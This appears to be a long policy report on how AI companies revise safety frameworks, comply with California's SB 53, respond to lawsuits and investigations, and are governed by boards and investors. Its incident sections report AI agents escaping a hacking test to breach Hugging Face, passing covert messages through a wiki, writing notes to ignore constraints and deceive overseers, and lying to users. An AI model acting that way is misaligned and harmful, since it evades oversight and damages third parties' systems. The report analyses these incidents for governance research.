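For each revision, Zhu matches every commitment in the old version, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model, to its counterpart in the new one and looks for material changes. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens after a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" counts as material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength doesn't.

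Zhu then reads the company's own account of the revision, which may be a list of changes, an announcement or a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. A change counts as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account points to the commitment, or to its general type, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

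strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it has had since 2023. In its list of changes, OpenAI fully announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and omitted 10. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only the full omissions, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. One of the omitted changes replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that lets OpenAI use outside evaluators at its discretion.

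The table gives the strict rate for the eight revisions Zhu traced that came with an account. "Weakened" includes commitments the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
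| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Across these revisions, companies did not fully announce 64% of material changes and did not flag 30% of them at all. The 64% figure falls to 49% if Zhu counts sections instead of individual commitments and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it.

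Zhu traced how companies' existing commitments changed from an old version to a new one, and 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure includes four revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them, but excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. However, a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 framework alone, and a new promise on a minor subject may not make up for a lost promise to stop a dangerous release.

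Companies were also less open about changes that weakened their safety policies. They did not fully announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened the policies. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous level of AI-driven research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company replaced this with acceleration beyond unspecified "historical rates", but its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu notes that this pattern is what would result from what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which an organization's formal policies diverge from its actual practice.

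The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The difference nearly disappears on the lenient measure, where companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The result depends on the line between announced and partially announced changes, which Zhu's coders disagreed about most. Most of those coders were versions of Claude, which helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the later checks. No person coded the documents independently of Zhu. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote some of the documents, which creates a potential conflict of interest, although the results are not especially favorable to Anthropic. The overall rates are more reliable, since they changed by only a few percentage points when the coder changed.

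### Did the law make revisions clearer?

The share of material changes that companies fully announced did not rise after January 2026, even though SB 53 makes large developers justify such changes. Zhu found that 60% were not fully announced in the three revisions before that date, compared with 67% in the five after it.

Three and five revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse or had no effect, especially as the companies differ. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Both companies kept the same chief executives throughout, so in each case the rules changed and the leaders didn't, yet they moved in opposite directions. (Naver may not fall under the Californian law, but leaving it out still gives 67%.)

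Google DeepMind improved, but in its account of the April 2026 revision it fully announced eight of the ten commitments it had strengthened and none of the six it had weakened.

There is also no sign yet that the risk of fines led companies to weaken their promises faster. Weakenings made up 78% of traced changes to their frameworks before the law took effect, when no one could penalise companies for breaking them, and 72% afterwards.

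A legal minimum may have led Microsoft to weaken one of its commitments. The company used to commit to reviewing its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the EU Code of Practice. In its list of changes, Microsoft said only that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The code allows companies to review their frameworks more often.

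Zhu thinks the American and European rules are wrong to focus on making companies justify changes to their frameworks, because a company can explain its reasons sincerely and at length without listing what changed. Anthropic's account of its largest revision was more than 14,000 words long and still left two-thirds of the changes at least partly unannounced. Accounts with more separate items tended to disclose more of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

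### Anthropic and xAI under the same law

Anthropic has come closest to what Zhu recommends. It has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, and no other company in the study publishes them. Zhu traced one revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, in full. The redline marked all five material changes, but the two summaries Anthropic published with it did not fully announce two of those changes.

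But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, which appeared in February 2026 and changed the policy more than any other revision. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised that if a model's capabilities called for stricter security, it would pause the model's training until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, the company promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

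Anthropic announced these changes openly, saying that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could meet in the current environment, and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. If that explanation is honest, competition changed the policy while the same people ran the company. Anthropic had already begun to retreat in October 2024, when it replaced its original commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's list of changes.

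Other changes in version 3.0 were harder to spot. Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and didn't mention this in its account of the changes. It also moved its commitments on security audits into the Frontier Compliance Framework without telling readers where they had gone. The framework includes a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers have no way to check the list.

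xAI has revised its framework four times and published no account of any revision. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Until then xAI had promised not to release a system that was dishonest half the time or more on a test called MASK. The new version replaced that limit with a general statement about whether risks are acceptable.

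SB 53 was in force by then and appears to require a published justification for this sort of revision. However, the act doesn't define the "material modification" that triggers the requirement, and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu did not find. The law can't explain why Anthropic usually publishes redlines and xAI publishes none, because both companies face the same law and both habits began before it took effect. The difference may come from their leaders, staff or customers, and studying documents can't show which.

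### Do companies do what their frameworks say?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It complained that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect.

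OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's staff, including its Safety Advisory Group, had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

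The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. In a case like this, SB 53 constrains a company mainly through the people who make those judgments, so it matters a good deal who holds the senior safety posts.

The Midas Project complained again in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for any of its next three major releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss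 of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

Unless OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, this is close to decoupling in its original sense. The company wrote one document describing how its practices comply with the law, but its staff seem to have used another to decide whether to release a model.

Both complaints came from outsiders who compared OpenAI's published documents. That method can't detect a company that runs tests badly but reports them thoroughly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can use the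 written record against them if their claims prove false.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are older than SB 53. Published promises may therefore expose a company to more than SB 53's fines, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep those promises vague.

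How much SB 53 eventually requires will depend on decisions that California has yet to make. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these include which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. They also say that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate companies' claims. A more detailed framework might have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before the release, since OpenAI's defence depended on wording that it admitted was unclear. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, so personnel influence regulators as well as companies.

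## Do lawsuits and investigations change what AI companies do and disclose?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot on its Character.AI service. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both companies have since tightened their rules for young users, but they also faced other pressure besides the lawsuits.

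### Two lawsuits over teenagers

Character Technologies announced new safety features the week Garcia sued. That December, a few days after two Texas families also sued, it announced a separate model for users under 18. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of their children's activity. Two months later a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and was not prepared, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

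The ban was the most drastic of these changes. It came a year after Garcia sued but only five months after the ruling, which would make sense if the company acted once it seemed more likely to lose. But it also came 16 days after California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, and one day after two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off them. The company mentioned regulators' questions and news reports. It also had a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who had started in June. The rules and the leader changed within months of each other, so nobody can tell from this episode which mattered more.

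OpenAI's case is easier to interpret because Sam Altman ran the company throughout. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it planned to add parental controls. It launched the controls on 29 September, 34 days later. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18. OpenAI had probably been considering parental controls already, since it promised them the day the lawsuit was filed, but the lawsuit may have sped them up.

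State and federal officials, as well as the Raines, pressed OpenAI that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart wrote jointly to the company about children's use of its products, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Bonta was also examining OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, which gave him leverage that no private plaintiff had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered OpenAI, Character Technologies and five other companies to explain how they protected children. A pending California bill, quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye (2025), called letting children use inadequately protected companion chatbots "a reckless social experiment". By 23 September Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by OpenAI's steps since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's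 *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

In the same weeks, Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers after a news investigation and a senator's inquiry. That suggests a company can make this kind of change without a lawsuit like the Raines'.

Besides changing its product, which is not policy conduct, OpenAI disclosed more. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million or so weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time. No law required OpenAI to publish the figure, and it does not seem to have published anything similar earlier, though ChatGPT had been out for almost three years.

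By October 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They accuse it of hurting children and of misleading people about its safety testing. The allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current product is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the teen version's protections don't work as intended. A company can release a safety feature in response to lawsuits without making sure it works.

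Lawsuits can change conduct when the sums are large enough. In August 2026 Meta settled a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The sum is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and Fortune notes that OpenAI is making a similar appeal. A company that bears a cost has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too, so a lawsuit about a product can also change which policies the company supports.

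### Companies warn about risks to themselves

Companies can be liable under securities law for what they tell investors about a risk, in addition to any liability for the harm itself. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can face legal action over misleading statements. OpenAI may soon have to make these disclosures. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that the company had filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

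In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' filings warn about the harms their AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and sorted both the incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had one filing from before the incident and one from after, and checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in either.

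Half of the incidents belonged to a risk type that the company never disclosed. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems) but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot from Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a student to die. Alphabet's filings warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet never mentioned in its filings.

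Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose the risks that they themselves face. The student could complain, sue or stop using Gemini. But a Turkish reader who loses access to independent news has no obvious claim against Google, so the harm costs Alphabet little.

This pattern partly follows from the law, which requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. A company that leaves out a harm to society may therefore be complying fully. But some defenders of this standard expect harms to other people to become risks for investors eventually, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. If that happened reliably, the gap in disclosure between system failures and harms to society should be much smaller than 65 percentage points.

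The gap in disclosure between system failures and harms to society also exists within companies, so who leads them can't explain much of it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk types of 66% of its system failures before they happened, but none of the risk types of its harms to society. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and zero. Across the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 in the full sample.

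Differences between companies are harder to interpret. Tesla had already disclosed the risk types of 93% of its incidents, but many of its incidents are crashes involving driver assistance, an obvious risk for a carmaker. Meta had disclosed the risk types of 41% of its incidents, and Amazon only 8 of 150. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon.

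Fraud is an exception. Frauds that use a company's AI ought to worry its investors, yet in 42% of these incidents the company never disclosed this type of risk. In most of the incidents, an outsider misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies seem to warn less about harms they won't have to pay for, but the study can't confirm this because it measures disclosures but not costs.

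Even when companies disclosed a risk, they rarely said it had happened. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Many of the warnings would fit almost any company that uses AI, much like the standard cyber warnings that followed the SEC's 2011 guidance.

The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began disclosing many types of risk at about the same time after ChatGPT's release, so Allmendinger and colleagues doubt that any single rule was responsible. Their sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

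### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and when

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly interfered with other organisations' computers. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but didn't know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified the attacker as its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

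In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed login details on other services in "a small number of cases". Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report, published on 26 August, showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

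In an earlier episode, in May and June, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a little-used German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the wiki on 21 June and that the posting stopped the next day, which suggests that someone at OpenAI knew by then. The public learned of the episode on 4 September from a report by outside researchers, and OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed it. The company said it had treated such behaviour as a research question to be covered in documents such as system cards, not as a security incident.

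OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting incidents. On 16 September it published the framework and the first six cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases.

| 2026 | Pressure from outside | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42 attorneys general investigate user safety | |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face reports the breach | Says its models were responsible |
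| 3 August | 15 attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | |
| 26 August | | Publishes a technical report |
| 4–5 September | Researchers reveal the wiki episode | Admits it had not disclosed it and promises a framework |
| 16 September | | Publishes the framework and six cases |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena | Says it has notified 100 third parties |
| Mid-October | FTC subpoenas become public; seven states sue on one day | Has now published 19 cases |
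| November | California sues; Arizona opens a criminal investigation | |

OpenAI's 100 notices and its "small number of cases" in July are counts of different things. Duball explains that the notices also went to organisations whose websites the models had disrupted or otherwise harmed.

SB 53 didn't require any of this to be disclosed. California said the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The report would have been confidential anyway. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

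### Did investigations cause the disclosures?

The evidence that investigations change disclosure would be convincing if an investigator demanded particular information, OpenAI then published it, and similar companies that were not under investigation published nothing comparable. Records of OpenAI's internal discussions would be even stronger evidence, and the lawsuits may eventually produce some.

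The order of events suggests that outsiders' exposure of the wiki episode, rather than California's subpoena, prompted OpenAI to disclose the first six cases. OpenAI promised the framework one day after the exposure and published the cases about two weeks before the subpoena. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the framework as a response to the episode. OpenAI also called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The researchers who published the report had no power to compel anyone to act.

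Investigations may still have made OpenAI more willing to publish. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported the letter from 15 Republican attorneys general a month before the wiki episode became public. A company that has to keep its records can expect to hand them over eventually, so it gains less by staying silent. The dates on which investigations become public can also mislead, because companies often learn about them earlier. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) made the FTC's subpoenas public in mid-October. But Duball had already mentioned press reports of an FTC investigation on 2 October, and OpenAI may have learned of it before then. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI on this kind of safety decision, which would have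 given them influence without a subpoena.

OpenAI published the other 13 cases in the month after 16 September, while the legal pressure was growing. But it had not been withholding all of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the last four published all happened in June, and that OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. Investigations may have affected how hard OpenAI looked for incidents as much as its willingness to publish them. By October it was also reporting faster, since it published one of the 19 cases, from 6 October, within ten days.

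Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could help, because the FTC subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). If Anthropic publishes its own incidents at a similar rate, legal pressure becomes a better explanation for OpenAI's disclosures. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely something particular to OpenAI, such as the embarrassment over the wiki. The end of the investigations will be another test, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI could stop publishing cases at any time.

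Altman was in charge throughout, so a change of leader can't explain why OpenAI became more open. We can't know whether another chief executive would have disclosed the wiki episode in June or kept quiet even after the researchers' report.

### When a disclosure becomes evidence

Disclosing an incident can also help plaintiffs. On 16 September OpenAI described a model that had written notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and notes about deceiving its overseers. Four weeks later states accused OpenAI of creating agents that lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. The states may have had other sources, but the resemblance is close enough to worry any company's lawyers. In November California filed its lawsuit over the cyberattacks, which the California Attorney General announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Arizona then opened a criminal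 investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026).

Liability can therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, depending on what a company is liable for. Suppose publishing a finding would cost a company $100 million in lawsuits. If it stays silent and the finding comes out anyway, it will pay the same $100 million plus $50 million for having concealed it. The company saves money by publishing only if

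chance of discovery × $150 million > $100 million,

which means a chance of discovery above 67%. The table shows how different legal changes would move that threshold.

| | Cost of publishing | Cost if a concealed finding comes out | Publishing is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $150 million | 67% |
| Higher damages for the harm | $300 million | $350 million | 86% |
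| Higher penalty for concealment | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |
| Legal protection for companies that report | $40 million | $150 million | 27% |

Higher damages for a harm give a company more reason to stay silent about it, and higher penalties for concealment reduce that incentive. Subpoenas and outside researchers discourage silence by making discovery more likely. California's lawsuit is partly about concealment, because it alleges that OpenAI misled the public. Florida sued earlier, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida is also suing Altman, and a threat to the chief executive personally may have more effect than one that falls only on shareholders.

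A company can also avoid creating evidence. After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators so that legal privilege protects the findings, and they sometimes ask the investigators not to write a full report. This may help the company in court, but its engineers and insurer learn less about what went wrong. An AI developer could do the same by investigating fewer of its models' suspicious actions or keeping the results with its lawyers. Outsiders would see fewer incidents and might conclude that the models had become safer.

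Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to restrict what its staff tell outsiders. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, during the review of the Hugging Face breach, Duball reports. No public evidence links the dismissals to the lawsuits.

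One response is to protect companies that report incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose requiring AI companies to disclose severe incidents, much as SEC-registered companies must disclose serious cyberattacks. For other incidents, they want a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. They also ask governments to clarify who is liable for what and to make voluntary reporting easier.

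In the aviation system, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would protect a company that reported a near miss but not one whose models had broken into somebody else's systems. Without such a limit, a company could escape liability for serious harm just by reporting it first. A database that hides companies' names can help engineers avoid one another's mistakes, but customers and legislators can't use it to find out which company is the most careless.

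Insurers could give companies another reason to document what went wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. A company would then lose money by not investigating properly, although its lawyers would still worry about who else might obtain the report. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers or a specialist AI insurance company and stand to gain from a larger market. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed.

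Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful that lawsuits are meant to create. If an insurer pays the damages, a company has a financial reason to be careful only if carelessness raises its premiums or ends its cover. That link is currently weak. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In a survey at Lloyd's of London, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, which leaves companies to pay for any harm themselves. That restores the incentive to be careful, but a small company may then be unable to compensate the people it harms.

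## Do investors, owners and government customers shape policy conduct?

Investors can put pressure on an AI company without suing it, by withholding money or, if they have enough votes, replacing the people who run it. A government that buys the company's products can cancel its contracts. No study has isolated the effect of these pressures on what AI companies tell legislators or publish about safety. The evidence consists of a few well-documented conflicts, most of them about who controls a company.

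### Who can remove whom

A company's board hires and dismisses its chief executive, so control depends largely on who chooses the directors.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose own directors choose their successors | Customers; Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority, and the seven co-founders control the vote on the rest | Customers; Amazon, Google and, since November 2026, public shareholders |
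| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half of the votes in its parent, Alphabet | Mainly advertising |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Mainly advertising |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX's other businesses and its stock-market listing in June 2026 |

Other shareholders in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, so unlike most of the executives in the CEO-effect studies, they don't face the threat of dismissal.

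OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. The people affected have no right to sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and courts rarely second-guess directors, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to give up profit but seldom forces them to.

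### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary.

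*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts how four of OpenAI's six directors used their power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Press reports suggested they also thought he was releasing products too hastily. Altman had clashed with one of the four, Helen Toner, over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

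On paper, OpenAI's board could act without anyone's consent, and its independent directors had no shares that could lose value. When the company's chief strategy officer protested that the directors had no right to let the company collapse, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

But the board couldn't make anyone work for OpenAI. On 19 November it appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Two days later the directors gave in, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the new board's meetings.

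*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI protected its board from shareholders, who had no votes, but not from the groups the company depended on: staff who owned equity and a supplier of computing power that was also its largest investor. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push AI companies towards profit whatever their charters require.

The staff had money at stake, because Thrive Capital, an investor that campaigned for Altman's return, had been due to lead a purchase of employees' shares. But the directors had explained very little about why they dismissed Altman, and many employees may have just wanted him back. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss him three days earlier, signed the letter. Nobody can tell from the 700 signatures how many employees signed because of the share sale.

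The crisis is evidence for both sides of the comparison. Investors and staff who were hard to replace overrode the board's formal authority, and they would have had similar power under another chief executive. But they used it to keep one particular person. The board named two replacements in three days, and neither ended the revolt. People would have had less reason to fight over who held the job if they had thought any competent chief executive would run OpenAI the same way.

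Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed their own cause. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever later founded a rival company. They compare this with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors tried to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, and later spun off its whole ice cream business.

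Two cases are too few to show that such boards usually fail, and OpenAI might have lost its safety-minded staff anyway. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Neither conflict was about a bill or a safety report, so while they show who is likely to win a fight for control of a company, they are only indirect evidence about who decides its policy conduct.

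### What investors and attorneys general obtained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap on investors' profits and make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit, which couldn't give up control without their approval. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, citing talks with their offices and with civic leaders.

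The final version took effect in October 2025, with Altman still in charge. Investors got the cap on their returns removed, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The reversal over control is better evidence of outside influence, because OpenAI gave up something it had publicly said it wanted, and did so after meeting officials who could block it. SoftBank's condition is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's management probably wanted to remove the cap anyway.

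The attorneys general also obtained several terms on safety:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company, and most of them must be independent of management.
- When directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

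The two officials can intervene if OpenAI breaks these terms. In one respect the terms go further than SB 53, which gives nobody the power to stop a release. But they bind only OpenAI, and the terms Fried and Reiter describe do not cover lobbying.

OpenAI's investors have kept a limited power to remove directors. The holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the new structure began, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, so Microsoft had 27/74, or 36%, of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes matched ownership, the other investors couldn't have removed anyone without Microsoft's agreement. The Foundation can immediately replace a dismissed director with another of its choice.

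Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains the directors any more than the old one did. In an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), he pointed out that nearly all the directors of the Foundation, which is supposed to check the company, also sit on the company's board, which he said Altman had selected. OpenAI has not published the safety committee's full powers, so outsiders can't easily judge how it uses them. Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure lowered its share price in a stock-market listing.

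### Anthropic's founders, trustees and staff

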